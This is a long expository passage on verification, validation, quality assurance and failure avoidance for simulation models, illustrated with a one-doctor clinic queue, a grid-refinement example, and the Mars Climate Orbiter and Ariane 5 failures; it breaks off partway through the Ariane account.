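# Verification, Validation, Quality Assurance and Failure Avoidance: From Simulation Models to Connected Devices and Highly Capable AI

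## What a simulation study is and how it can go wrong

Engineers use verification, validation, quality assurance and failure avoidance to make simulation models dependable. Verification means checking that a model or system matches its specification. Validation means checking that it is adequate for its intended use in the real world. Quality assurance is the set of planned activities an organisation uses to make sure that all parts of the work meet stated criteria. Failure avoidance means identifying how a study or system could fail and removing or blocking the causes beforehand. Tuncer Ören, a computer scientist at the University of Ottawa, brought the four together in work spanning 1981 to the 2020s. How far they apply to networks of connected devices and highly capable AI systems is a newer question, and answering it requires some care about what the terms originally meant in simulation.

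### Simulation as experiment

Definitions of simulation differ in scope. Ören (2009), in *Modeling and Simulation*, quotes a NATO master plan that defines simulation as the execution of models over time. For uses other than training and entertainment, he defines it as "goal-directed experimentation with dynamic models", where a dynamic model is one whose state changes over time. He objects that people who take a programmer's view focus on running the program and lose sight of the experiment. Even when the program has no defects, an experimenter can choose the wrong question or conditions, or read too much into the results. A definition that covers only running the program leaves out these errors.

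*Verification, Validation and Testing* (Balci, 1998) follows one such experiment from complaint to decision. Drivers in Blacksburg, Virginia, complained to the town about waiting too long at a junction during rush hour, and the town hired a consulting company. The junction was the modelled system, the real or planned system that a simulation represents (the technical literature calls it the simuland). A model's intended use is the question it has to answer or the decision it has to support. Here the question was which operating policy would reduce the average rush-hour wait on each path through the junction to an acceptable level. The candidates included different light timings, stop signs and new lanes.

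A conceptual model is a description, made before any programming, of what the simulation will represent and how. The consultants' conceptual model covered eleven lanes, with gaps between vehicles that followed probability distributions fitted to measurements. It left out pedestrians, bicycles and emergency vehicles, whose effect the consultants judged negligible. The computer model is the executable program that implements the conceptual model.

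The consultants then ran the program under three light timings, the current one and two alternatives, and recorded fourteen average waiting times. In each run, they let 1,000 vehicles through before collecting data on the next 10,000. They repeated this thirty times, using the same random number seeds for each timing to compare all three under identical conditions. Such choices make up the experimental frame, the conditions under which somebody observes a system or its model. *Concepts and Criteria to Assess Acceptability of Simulation Studies* (Ören, 1981) includes in the frame the variables to observe, the schedule of inputs, the starting and stopping conditions, and how the data are collected and condensed.

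Whether the experiment found a successful timing depends on how the question is worded. Balci gives the aim as finding the timing with the lowest average wait in every lane, and no timing met that standard. But one timing met the standard of the original question because it brought every wait down to an acceptable level, and the town adopted it.

Any model's adequacy depends on its use. According to the US Department of Defense's *Key Concepts of VV&A* (2001), a simulation's credibility depends on the capabilities and accuracy that the application needs, and has no absolute measure. (The A stands for accreditation, an authority's official decision that people may use a model for a stated purpose.) Adequacy also depends on the conditions being simulated. The Blacksburg model assumed a constant rate of arrivals, which was reasonable for the evening rush hour, but Balci warns that the model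 would be invalid for the whole period from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. A model's validated range, which Balci calls its "domain of applicability", is the set of conditions under which analysts have compared it with reality and found it adequate.

Other terms also vary from author to author. Balci uses "conceptual model" only for what the modeller has in mind, and calls a version that other people can read and judge a "communicative model". Paul Davis, a RAND Corporation analyst, tabulates the competing vocabularies in the part on validation that he wrote for *Reliability and Quality Assurance of M&S* (Ören, Graciano Neto, Davis and colleagues, 2023; "M&S" means modelling and simulation). He attributes the differences to work that developed in parallel streams. He finds the underlying distinctions useful because they separate three kinds of error: the knowledge about the real system may be mistaken,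 the model may represent that knowledge badly, or the program may not reflect the model.

In practice the stages overlap. Davis observes that a conceptual model rarely exists apart from the program, since many modellers start writing code at once and experiment with whatever runs. Anyone who later wants to dispute the assumptions has to work them out from the code or trust the documentation.

### A clinic with one doctor

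The Blacksburg junction has too many parts to check by hand, so a walk-in clinic with one doctor is an easier example for illustrating the different kinds of checking. Patients arrive at random and independently of one another, 10 an hour on average, so the mean gap between arrivals is 6 minutes. Consultations average 5 minutes and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so the probability that one lasts longer than *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/5). About 18% end within the first minute, 37% run past 5 minutes and 5% run past 15. The doctor sees patients in order of arrival, nobody leaves before being seen, and the waiting room never fills.

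The previous paragraph is a conceptual model. The computer model would be a short program that draws random gaps between arrivals and random consultation lengths, and keeps track of the queue. Suppose the intended use is to help the practice decide whether the average wait justifies hiring a second doctor. The doctor has 50 minutes of work in an average hour and could see 12 patients an hour if somebody were always waiting. A queue still forms because arrivals bunch together and some consultations run long.

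The analyst still has to choose the experimental frame, and that choice changes the answer. A program that starts with an empty waiting room at nine and stops at noon will on average give shorter waits than one that runs for months of simulated time and discards the beginning, because a queue takes time to build up. Neither result is a mistake, but a practice that opens with an empty waiting room every morning should probably care more about the nine-to-noon result. An analyst who has learnt to look for long-run averages may well deliver the other one.

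In the example, nearly one consultation in five ends within a minute, which should seem odd to anyone who has been to a doctor. The exponential assumption is convenient because it makes exact calculation possible, but it may not match a real clinic, and careful programming cannot show whether it does.

### Fault, error and failure

Much of the simulation literature uses the words fault, error and failure loosely. The 2023 chapter by Ören and his co-authors alphabetically lists 360 types of error, from absolute error to zero-scale error. Elsewhere it groups failure, mistake, error, fault, defect and five other terms as things that might compromise reliability, without distinguishing between them. Engineers who specialise in dependable computing define the three words more strictly. To them, a fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the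 wrong service that results.

Suppose the clinic program keeps a counter of waiting patients. It adds one when a patient arrives and subtracts one when the doctor calls a patient in from the queue. The programmer has overlooked the patient who arrives when the doctor is free and walks straight in, so the program adds one for this patient and never subtracts it. The missing subtraction is a fault, which has no effect until such a patient arrives. From then on the counter is too high, which is an error. The error does not affect the report if the practice asked only for waiting times and the program calculates these from the clock times of arrival and call. But if the practice asked for the average length of the queue, the report is wrong, which is a failure.

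A tester who checked only waiting times would pass this program, and that would be the right decision for the practice's present purpose. The program would become a problem if somebody reused it a year later to decide how many chairs to buy.

A simulation can have a fault in its conceptual model even if its code is correct. For example, the model might leave out a group of patients who book ahead, and the program could still implement that model without error.

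### Three wrong decisions

Every study ends with somebody deciding whether to rely on it. Balci sorts the ways of getting this wrong into three, which he calls Type I, Type II and Type III errors. ("Error" here means a wrong decision, which has nothing to do with the internal state of a program.)

A Type I error is the rejection of results that are sufficiently credible. The practice manager might reject an adequate model because waits on one bad Tuesday were twice the model's average, even though a single day can easily differ that much by chance. Balci calls the probability of this error the model builder's risk. The error mostly wastes development work, but the practice may also make a worse choice without the model's results.

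A Type II error occurs when people accept invalid results as sufficiently valid. If half of the clinic's patients come in the first hour after opening, a model with a steady 10 arrivals an hour will understate the morning queue, and the manager who trusts it will turn down a second doctor the patients need. Balci calls the probability of this error the model user's risk, and points out that the consequences can be catastrophic when critical decisions rest on the results.

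With a fixed amount of data from the real clinic, reducing one of the two risks increases the other. A stricter test of agreement rejects more bad models but also more good ones, and a more lenient test rejects fewer of both. More data can reduce both risks, but collecting it costs money. In 1981, Balci and Robert Sargent showed how to quantify the two risks for models with more than one output that are validated by statistical hypothesis testing.

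Solving the wrong problem, the Type III error, is not part of this trade-off. It occurs when the problem the analysts formulated does not completely contain the actual problem. For example, patients may be complaining about the days they spend trying to get through on the telephone while the analysts are modelling the minutes they spend in the waiting room. Comparing the model with the waiting room would not reveal that the analysts had chosen the wrong problem, because the model could match the waiting room perfectly and still be irrelevant to the complaint.

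Balci's flowchart puts the question about the formulated problem before any question about the model. He counts checking the problem statement as part of verification, validation and testing, which he applies to every stage of a study. Others define validation as a relation between a model and a real system. Under that narrower definition, the check must belong to some other activity, which is one argument for activities broader than verification and validation.

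### How the four-part scheme grew

Verification and validation are older than the scheme. Sargent and Balci's history of the subject goes back to a 1959 paper by Conway, Johnson and Maxwell, which discussed validation as one of the problems in using a simulator. Ören's 1981 article extended the assessment from the model to the whole study, with a table of criteria for judging the results, data, model, experiment, program and methods. Balci later cited the article as material an organisation could use to build a quality assurance programme.

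In 2009, failure avoidance joined verification and validation (V&V) and quality assurance (QA) as a third approach. Yilmaz and Ören (2009) wrote a chapter on it, subtitled "Beyond Conventional V&V and QA", for *Agent-Directed Simulation and Systems Engineering*, a book they edited on combining simulation with software agents (programs that act with some autonomy). The chapter has a part headed "What Can Go Wrong" and gives each of the three approaches its own heading as a "paradigm". In *Enhancing quality of supply chain nodes simulation studies by failure avoidance*, Longo and Ören (2010) tried the idea on a supply-chain simulation and claimed only that its potential was worth exploring.

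Ören's *Some Normative Views* (2014), presented at a conference panel in Vienna, lists failure avoidance, quality assurance, and verification and validation on one slide. The next slide adds the caption "To explore more cases in a systematic way". Ören returned to the list in *Grand Challenges in Modeling and Simulation* (2020), under the question of whether simulation could become more reliable. He treats verification and validation as one paradigm, for a total of three, but counting them separately gives four activities.

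The scheme then entered a reference work, the *Body of Knowledge for Modeling and Simulation* (2023), which Ören, Zeigler and Tolk edited for the Society for Modeling and Simulation International. Davis wrote on validation in chapter 7. That chapter has "quality assurance" in its title and separate sections on validation, verification and failure avoidance, but none on quality assurance itself. Ören describes quality assurance there as more comprehensive than verification and validation, and adds that advanced simulation systems also need failure avoidance.

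People who picture such a scheme tend to speak of layers, a word with two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first sense, each layer is a wider question. Verification of the clinic program checks whether it draws consultations with a mean of 5 minutes, and validation checks whether its waits are close enough to the clinic's real ones to decide about a second doctor. Quality assurance includes those questions and adds others about the arrival records, the design of the runs and the wording of the report. Under failure avoidance, the practice would ask how the study could lead it into a bad decision, such as by someone applying the result to the influenza season. Ören's caption about exploring more cases fits this first sense.

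In the second sense, common in safety engineering, a layer is a separate barrier that can still stop an accident after another has failed. For example, a smoke alarm still sounds when somebody has propped the fire door open. Asking a wider question does not automatically add such a barrier. If one analyst misreads the clinic's arrival log and everyone else works from the resulting figures, the mistake can pass through all four activities.

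## Verification: checking that the model was built as specified

Verification is the narrowest of the four activities, but authors disagree about how narrow. For Balci, verifying a model means showing that it has been converted from one form into another as intended and with sufficient accuracy. The forms include the problem statement, the conceptual model, the flowchart and the program, so each conversion needs checking. He classes a check as validation if it compares the model's behaviour with that of the real system, and otherwise as verification.

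Sargent's version covers only the end of that chain. Valdemar Vicente Graciano Neto summarises it in Ören, Zeigler and Tolk's *Body of Knowledge for Modeling and Simulation* as ensuring that the model's implementation is correct and executes correctly.

In the same handbook, Bernard Zeigler distinguishes a model, which is a set of instructions for generating behaviour, from a simulator, which is whatever carries them out, such as a processor, a network of processors or a human mind. A simulator is correct if it is guaranteed to produce the model's outputs over time from a given starting state and given inputs. Verification means proving this. One simulator usually runs many models, so a single proof can cover a class of them. Zeigler's main example is the class of models written in DEVS (Discrete Event System Specification), a formal language he developed to describe systems that change at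 separate moments.

The same mistake can be a verification failure under one definition but not under another. Suppose a programmer sets up the one-doctor clinic in a commercial simulation package and types 4 minutes for the average consultation instead of 5. Balci and Sargent would both call this a failure of verification, because the program departs from the conceptual model. Under Zeigler's definition, whether the simulator is correct depends on what counts as the model. If the model is the file with the 4 in it, the simulator is correct because the package executes that file perfectly, but if the model is the written description, the simulator is incorrect.

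The definitions also differ in their standard of proof. Balci's "sufficient accuracy" leaves room for judgement, while Zeigler requires a guarantee. But under all three definitions, people can verify the clinic program without visiting the clinic.

### Four families of technique

Balci describes more than 75 techniques, most of them from software engineering, and sorts them into four families, from least to most mathematical: informal, static, dynamic and formal. Many of the techniques also apply to validation.

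Informal techniques depend on people reading and judging, although the procedure can be strict. In an inspection, a team of four to six people examines one product of the study, such as the model design. The designer explains it, and the members study the documents on their own before they meet. In the meeting, a reader leads them through the design while they work through a checklist and a recorder writes down the faults. The designer corrects the faults only after the meeting, and the moderator then checks that the corrections have resolved every fault without adding new ones. For the clinic, the checklist might include the question of what happens when a patient arrives and the doctor is free, which would have led the team to the missing subtraction in the counter of waiting patients.

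Static techniques examine the design or the code without running it. One of them, symbolic evaluation, follows the program with symbols in place of numbers. Balci gives a short function that calculates when the next job arrives. It sets a variable Z to −30 times the current clock time, then uses one formula if Z is negative and another if it is not. Since the clock never goes below zero, the second formula applies only when the clock is at zero, where both formulas give the same answer. A tester who looked only at the outputs could not tell that the second formula never makes a difference, which is presumably not what the programmer intended. Symbolic evaluation is hard to apply to large programs because the number of paths grows very quickly, and loops make it harder still.

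In dynamic techniques, people run the program and watch it. In one of these, assertion checking, the modeller writes into the program a statement that should always be true, and the computer tests it during the run. A good assertion for the clinic is that the counter of waiting patients is zero whenever the doctor is free. With the faulty counter, this assertion would fail the first time the doctor ran out of patients, long before anybody asked for the average queue. Assertions slow the program down, so Balci advises modellers who need the speed to switch them off but leave them in the code, where they document what the modeller meant.

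Formal techniques rest on mathematical proof. The method of inductive assertions places a statement at the beginning and end of each path through the program, and the prover shows that if the first statement is true, the code in between makes the second one true. Suppose the clinic program takes patients in order of arrival and does two things for each:

1. It sets the start of the consultation to the patient's arrival or the end of the previous consultation, whichever is later.
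2. It sets the end of the consultation to the start plus the consultation's length.

The assertion is that no consultation so far has started before the patient arrived, and no two have overlapped. It is true before the first patient because there have been no consultations yet. If it is true before a given patient, it is still true afterwards, because step 1 rules out both an early start and an overlap, and step 2 cannot put the end before the start. By induction, it holds for every patient. The program must also finish, which it does because the list of patients is finite.

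The proof covers every possible sequence of arrivals and consultation lengths, which no number of test runs could do. But the same proof would still work if the programmer had typed 4 minutes instead of 5, because the average is not part of the assertion.

### Checking the clinic against an exact answer

A better way to catch the wrong average is to run the program on a problem with a known answer. According to queueing theory, the average time a patient spends at the clinic, including both the wait and the consultation, is 1/(μ − λ) hours. Here μ is the number of patients the doctor could see in an hour without a pause, and λ is the number who arrive in an hour. With μ = 12 and λ = 10, the answer is 1/(12 − 10) hour, or 30 minutes.

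To derive the formula, let *T* be the average time in minutes. One patient arrives every 6 minutes on average, so by Little's law the clinic contains *T*/6 patients on average over a long period. Because arrivals are random and independent, a new patient also finds *T*/6 patients there on average. Each of them needs another 5 minutes of the doctor's time on average. This includes the patient already with the doctor, because under an exponential distribution the time a consultation has already taken does not affect how much longer it will last. Adding the new patient's own 5 minutes gives *T* = 5(*T*/6 + 1), so *T* = 30.

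With 4-minute consultations the equation becomes *T* = 4(*T*/6 + 1), and *T* is 12. A tester who expects about 30 minutes and gets about 12 knows that the program has a fault, but not where it is. Without the formula the fault could easily go unnoticed, because 12 minutes is a plausible time to spend at a clinic.

Small faults are harder to detect because the simulated patients are random. In a clinic this busy, an average over 10,000 patients is typically off by about 3 minutes by chance. If a fault shortened consultations to 4.9 minutes, the average would be about 27 minutes, which the tester could easily attribute to chance. Simulating a million patients would reduce the typical error to about 20 seconds, making the fault obvious.

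Other faults don't change the average. If the program called in the most recent arrival first, patients would still spend 30 minutes in the clinic on average, because the doctor would work at the same pace and the same number of people would be waiting. But individual times would vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 92 minutes instead of 30. So the tester should compare the spread as well as the average.

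Balci recommends comparing part of a model with an exact solution, where one exists, as a way of assessing validity. This looks more like verification by his own distinction, because the comparison uses no measurements from the real system.

Most models that people simulate have no exact solution, but a tester can often temporarily simplify the program to a version that does. For example, if the practice later replaces the exponential consultation lengths with realistic ones, the tester can switch back to exponential lengths, check that the result is 30 minutes, and then restore the realistic version. This tests the queue-handling code that both versions share, but not the code that generates the realistic lengths.

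### Numerical models and grid refinement

The clinic program jumps from one event to the next and can calculate the time of each almost exactly. Heat, air flow and mechanical stress change continuously, so programs that model them usually divide time or space into a grid and calculate approximate values at the grid points. Numerical error is the difference between these values and the exact solution of the equations, and it exists even when the program has no fault.

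Engineers separate two kinds of verification. In code verification, they check that the program solves its equations correctly, usually on a problem with a known solution. In solution verification, they estimate the numerical error in one particular result when nobody knows the exact solution.

Suppose the clinic's heating goes off at closing time, when the waiting room is 10 degrees warmer than the street. The difference shrinks at an hourly rate of a quarter of its current value, so after four hours it is exactly 10/e, or about 3.679 degrees. The program advances in steps of *h* hours, each time multiplying the difference by 1 − *x* + *x*²/2, where *x* = *h*/4. The last term allows for the room cooling more slowly as it gets colder. In a second version of the program, the programmer forgot this term. The tester runs both versions with one-hour steps, then with half-hour and quarter-hour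 steps.

| Step | Intended program (degrees) | Numerical error | Faulty program (degrees) | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3.7253 | 0.0465 | 3.164 | 0.515 |
| 30 minutes | 3.6893 | 0.0105 | 3.436 | 0.243 |
| 15 minutes | 3.6813 | 0.0025 | 3.561 | 0.118 |

In theory, the intended method's numerical error is roughly proportional to *h*² when the steps are small, so halving the step should divide the error by about 4. The exponent 2 is the order of the method. The observed order is the exponent calculated from the results. When the step is halved, it equals log(larger error/smaller error) divided by log 2. For the last two rows, the observed order is log(0.0105/0.0025)/log 2, or about 2.1, for the intended program and about 1.0 for the faulty program.

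The faulty program still approaches the right answer as the steps shrink. Somebody who checked only that the results were converging would probably accept it, and would then need far smaller steps than a correct program would need to get an accurate result. Comparing the observed order of convergence with the theoretical one reveals the fault.

In solution verification the exact answer is unknown, so the engineer has no error columns and must work from the differences between results. For the intended program, the results differ by 0.0360 degrees between the first two runs and 0.0080 between the last two, which gives a ratio of 4.5 and an observed order of about 2.2. If the errors keep shrinking by the same ratio, the error remaining in the 15-minute run is about 0.0080/(4.5 − 1), or 0.0023 degrees, which is close to the true error of 0.0025. The estimate would be less trustworthy if the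 steps were too coarse for the errors to shrink regularly.

Code verification should come first, because a program can solve the wrong equation very accurately. If the programmer had typed a fifth instead of a quarter for the cooling rate, the results would still settle, at about 4.49 degrees, with an observed order close to 2 and a small error estimate.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999 NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, after a program on the ground reported thruster data in the wrong units. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and monitored it in flight, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its course. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) reconstructs how the wrong units led to the loss.

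The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft gradually added to the wheels' momentum, so the thrusters had to fire occasionally to remove the excess, and each firing also pushed the orbiter slightly off course. A ground program called SM_FORCES, for "small forces", calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The program supplied the values in pound-seconds, although the interface specification required newton-seconds. Since a pound of force is 4.45 newtons, the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

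The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected, because the orbiter's lopsided solar array increased the effect of sunlight. Engineers had planned a daily half-turn to cancel this effect, but they dropped the plan and did not tell the navigators.

The last course correction was meant to bring the orbiter to an altitude of 226 kilometres at its first closest approach to Mars. Over the following week, the navigators' estimates fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival they fell to as low as 110. The team considered 80 kilometres the lowest survivable altitude. When navigators later repeated the calculation with the right units, they got an altitude of 57 kilometres.

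This was a clear failure of verification by either Balci's definition or Sargent's, because the specification was right and the program did not match it. A test with one thruster firing of known impulse would have revealed the error, because the file would have shown 1 for every 4.45 newton-seconds.

Nobody ran such a test or caught the fault in some other way, for several reasons. According to NASA's safety bulletin *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used the interface specification properly. The 1999 board found no sign of an end-to-end test of the ground software and could not tell whether anyone had verified it independently. The board also reported that staff lacked training in recognising the program as critical to the mission.

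Testing each side separately might not have helped, because the navigation software could process a number in either unit. Balci lists a class of fault called interface misunderstanding, in which one part of a program uses another without meeting its assumptions. Testers find such faults by running the parts together.

The team had further chances to catch the error during the flight. For the first four months the navigators could not use the files because of formatting faults. They started using them in April 1999, and within about a week it was apparent that the files understated the effect of the firings. But the navigators could directly measure motion only along the line between the orbiter and Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to it. The orbiter's software, which used metric units, sent its own figures for the velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators learnt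 of them only long after launch. They also tried to resolve the discrepancies by email instead of filing them in the formal reporting system, and lost track of the problem.

NASA's two accounts differ in emphasis. The 1999 board named the failure to use metric units as the root cause and listed weak verification and validation among eight contributing causes. The 2009 bulletin attributes the loss to verification and validation that did not confirm that the software met its requirements. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Stone, then JPL's director, was closer to the second view, citing an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The second view seems more useful because people will sometimes get units wrong, and the board observed that projects usually have processes that catch mistakes before they become critical.

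### The limits of verification

Verification checks a model against its specification, so it does not detect mistakes in the specification itself. If the Mars specification had wrongly called for pound-seconds while the navigation software still expected newton-seconds, SM_FORCES would have matched its specification and NASA would still have lost the orbiter.

The clinic program has the same weakness. Its average matches the formula's 30 minutes because both assume that consultation times are exponentially distributed. If every real consultation lasted exactly 5 minutes, patients would spend an average of only 17.5 minutes at the clinic, and the program would overstate this by 12.5 minutes despite being fully verified. Discovering the error would require validation, in which the practice compares the program's output with clinic records.

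Another problem with testing is that it only samples a program's behaviour. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible paths. Balci warns that 1,000 successful tests should not inspire confidence just because 1,000 is a large number. Confidence should depend on how much of the range of allowable inputs the tests cover.

Testers can improve their chances of finding faults by choosing inputs where faults are likely. In one of Balci's examples, a traffic model sends a car left if a random number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.2, right if it is above 0.2 and at most 0.55, and straight on otherwise. He would test 0.199999, 0.2 and 0.200001, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. Even a well-chosen sample can miss a fault. Balci, in *Principles of Verification, Validation, Quality Assurance, and Certification of M&S Applications*, concludes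 that people should regard verification and validation as ways to build confidence, since they cannot establish the accuracy of a large model with certainty.

Formal proof avoids sampling, but it applies only to the formal description the prover works with. In 1998 Balci wrote that nobody could yet apply proof of correctness to even a reasonably complex simulation model. Researchers have since proved some substantial programs correct, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. Those proofs also depend on formal descriptions of what the software should do and of the machine or language beneath it.

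Model checking is more automatic. A tool explores every state that a formal model can reach and reports any behaviour that violates a stated property. Zeigler, in the handbook edited by Ören and colleagues, describes how Laura Humphrey used the model checker SPIN on designs for groups of drones. In one case the property was that the drones would eventually visit every sensor on the ground. Humphrey had some success, but the method could handle only a few drones and sensors, because the number of states multiplies with each one added. If a drone can be in any of 20 positions, two drones have 400 joint positions and ten have about 10 trillion.

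Humphrey also had to simplify the model to keep it small enough. In the model, drones and sensors could communicate only when they were in the same place, and no message ever went wrong. Real radio links do not work this way, so the proof does not show whether real drones would visit every sensor.

Zeigler suggests building a more realistic simulation and showing that each of its steps corresponds to a step in the simple model (a relation called a homomorphism). Under the original assumptions, the proven property should then hold in the simulation too. He considers this more questionable once messages can fail, and says the general theory of which properties carry over is unsettled. But he argues that, under certain conditions, a close correspondence makes it more probable that the property carries over. For a particular design, engineers can also run the realistic simulation with failing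 messages to see whether the drones still reach every sensor, but this tests only a sample of cases.

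## Validation: checking that the model is adequate for its use

The clinic program agrees with queueing theory, but nobody has yet compared it with a real clinic. Validation requires that comparison and a standard for how closely the two must agree. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, calls a model valid for a set of conditions if its accuracy is within the range its purpose requires. He says analysts should specify that range before they start building the model or very soon afterwards. An analyst who waits for the results can always choose a range that the model meets. A model that has to answer several questions must be judged separately for each, as the clinic program with the faulty counter was.

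### Kinds of validity

Sargent divides validation into three parts. In conceptual model validation, analysts check that the theories and assumptions behind the model are correct and that it represents the real system well enough for its purpose. They can test what Sargent calls face validity by asking people who know the system whether the model seems reasonable. A doctor would probably object to the clinic model's many consultations of under a minute, so the analyst would learn of the problem before writing any code.

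Data validity means that the data used to build, test and run the model are adequate and correct. If the clinic's receptionist logs arrivals in batches whenever the desk is quiet, the log will show patients arriving in clumps. A model fitted to that log will overestimate the queue's length, even if its other assumptions are sensible.

In operational validation, analysts run the program and check whether its output is accurate enough across the conditions in which people will use the model. Failing under one set of conditions makes the model invalid for the intended range as a whole. Sargent notes that testing every set usually costs too much, and a model that passes under many of them may still fail under the rest.

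A model can also produce accurate output for the wrong reasons. Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* uses three kinds of validity that Zeigler distinguished in 1985. A model has replicative validity if it matches data the modeller already has, and predictive validity if it matches data nobody has collected yet. It has structural validity if it also produces the real system's behaviour in the same way the system does.

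Troitzsch's example is a model of about 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate. In the 1950s and 1960s almost every school had either mostly male or mostly female teachers, but by the early 1970s the staffs had become mixed. The model reproduced this change from three assumptions:

- Women and men had the same overall chance of filling a vacancy.
- Men stayed in their jobs about twice as long as women.
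- A school was more likely to get a new female teacher if it already had a high proportion of women.

But the ministry officials did not assign teachers at random. Most small towns could not afford separate schools for boys and girls, so the schools became mixed, and their staffs became mixed as a result. Troitzsch calls the model's result "a nice prediction (or at least retrodiction), but a poor explanation".

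Paul Davis, in the handbook edited by Ören and colleagues, replaces the single verdict on a model with five separate judgements of how well it describes a system, explains the causes of the system's behaviour, reproduces its past behaviour (postdiction), helps people explore what could happen under different assumptions, and predicts what will happen. The school model does well at postdiction but badly at explanation. It would also be poor for exploration. Because the model contains no pupils, a minister could not use it to find out what would have happened if the towns had kept separate schools.

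### Twenty days at the clinic

Suppose the practice records how long patients spend at the clinic on 20 days. The daily averages have a mean of 41 minutes and a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The model gives 30 minutes, and the manager had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 5 minutes.

The observed gap is 11 minutes, but another 20 days would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error of the mean is 12/√20, or about 2.7 minutes. With 20 observations, a 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors, or about 5.6 minutes, in each direction, so the interval for the gap runs from about 5.4 to 16.6 minutes. The whole interval is above 5 minutes, so the model fails.

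This calculation assumes that the 20 days are independent and comparable. It also compares the model's long-run average with the average for a clinic that opens with an empty waiting room. Starting the program with an empty waiting room each morning would bring its average below 30 minutes and widen the gap, so the model would also fail this fairer comparison. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the example treats 41 minutes as a long-run average too.

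Analysts often test instead whether the model and the real system have exactly the same mean, which is a poor test of adequacy. If the practice had recorded only 5 days with the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would have run from about −4 to 26 minutes. It would have included zero, so the model would have passed for lack of data. With thousands of days, a model that was wrong by 20 seconds would probably fail.

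*A Theory of Structural Model Validity in Simulation* makes the related criticism that many published statistical validation techniques give a pass or a fail without any measure of accuracy. Yet the usual definition of validation, which Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) repeat, concerns the degree to which a model accurately represents the real world for its intended uses. The interval is more useful to the manager than a pass or a fail because it shows her that the model is probably wrong by about 11 minutes, and that if the tolerance had been 6 minutes, the data would not have settled whether the model was accurate enough.

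### Uncertainty in the model's own figure

The test treated the model's prediction of 30 minutes as exact, but it is exact only if patients arrive at exactly 10 an hour and consultations average exactly 5 minutes. Uncertainty quantification includes estimating how much uncertainty in such figures could change a model's results. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) hold that analysts must quantify the uncertainty in the input data to judge whether a model is valid.

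Suppose the practice got its figure of 10 an hour by counting about 4,400 patients over 440 hours in earlier months. Because arrivals are random, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 9.7 to 10.3. The formula from queueing theory gives average times of 26 and 35 minutes at those rates. The doctor is so close to full capacity that a 3% change in arrivals changes the average time by around 15%.

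The model's figure therefore has its own standard error of about 2.3 minutes. Independent standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 3.5 minutes here. The interval for the gap widens to roughly 4 to 18 minutes. Because it now includes some values below 5 minutes, the model no longer clearly fails, but it doesn't pass either. The best estimate of the gap is still 11 minutes, so the manager would be unwise to rely on the model.

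More records would reduce both of these uncertainties, but not, by themselves, the uncertainty about the form of the model. The range of 26 to 35 minutes is based on exponential consultation lengths, and with fixed lengths the average was 17.5 minutes. An analyst who varies only the numbers in a model can easily report a narrow range that leaves out the largest source of uncertainty.

### Calibration and fresh data

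The analyst now tries to repair the model and suspects that real consultations vary more than the exponential distribution allows. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average time for any distribution of consultation lengths, provided that patients arrive at random and see one doctor:

*T* = *s* + λ*s*²(1 + *C*²) / (2(1 − λ*s*))

Here *s* is the mean consultation length in minutes, λ is the number of arrivals per minute, and *C*² is the squared coefficient of variation of consultation length (the variance divided by the square of the mean). With *s* = 5 and λ = 1/6, the formula reduces to *T* = 5 + 12.5(1 + *C*²).

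An exponential distribution has a *C*² of 1, which gives the familiar 30 minutes. Greater variability lengthens the queue even if the mean stays the same, because one very long consultation delays everybody behind it, and a very short one can't make up the time if nobody is waiting. Setting *C*² to 1.88 raises the standard deviation of the consultation lengths from 5 to about 6.9 minutes and gives 5 + 12.5 × 2.88, or 41 minutes.

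The model now matches the records exactly only because the analyst chose a *C*² of 1.88 to make it match. The analyst could have matched any average of 17.5 minutes or more by choosing a suitable *C*². Adjusting a model's parameters to improve its agreement with data is called calibration. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, distinguishes calibration from validation and traces through the ecological literature the idea that a test needs data independent of the data used to build the model.

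The practice could get independent evidence by recording another 20 days and comparing their average with the calibrated model's 41 minutes, or by timing the consultations and checking whether their standard deviation is close to 6.9 minutes. Timing the consultations would probably teach the analyst more, because it tests the assumption behind the repair. If the standard deviation were 5 minutes, patients would be spending 41 minutes at the clinic for some other reason.

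Fresh records from the same clinic still cover only the conditions on those days. Rykiel uses the word "qualification" for testing a validated model on new cases to find out how far its range extends. If the context changes, he writes, people must validate the model again, although its earlier validation still holds for the earlier context. (For a digital twin, a simulation that receives continuing data from a real object, this becomes a standing task.)

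### Ariane 5 flight 501

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket shows what can happen when engineers use a component outside its validated range. The component was flight software rather than a simulation, and engineers had reused it from another rocket, where it had worked. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a number that grew too large.

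The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. Their design, and especially their software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this had allowed the launch team to resume a countdown after a late hold without spending 45 minutes or more realigning the unit. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software.

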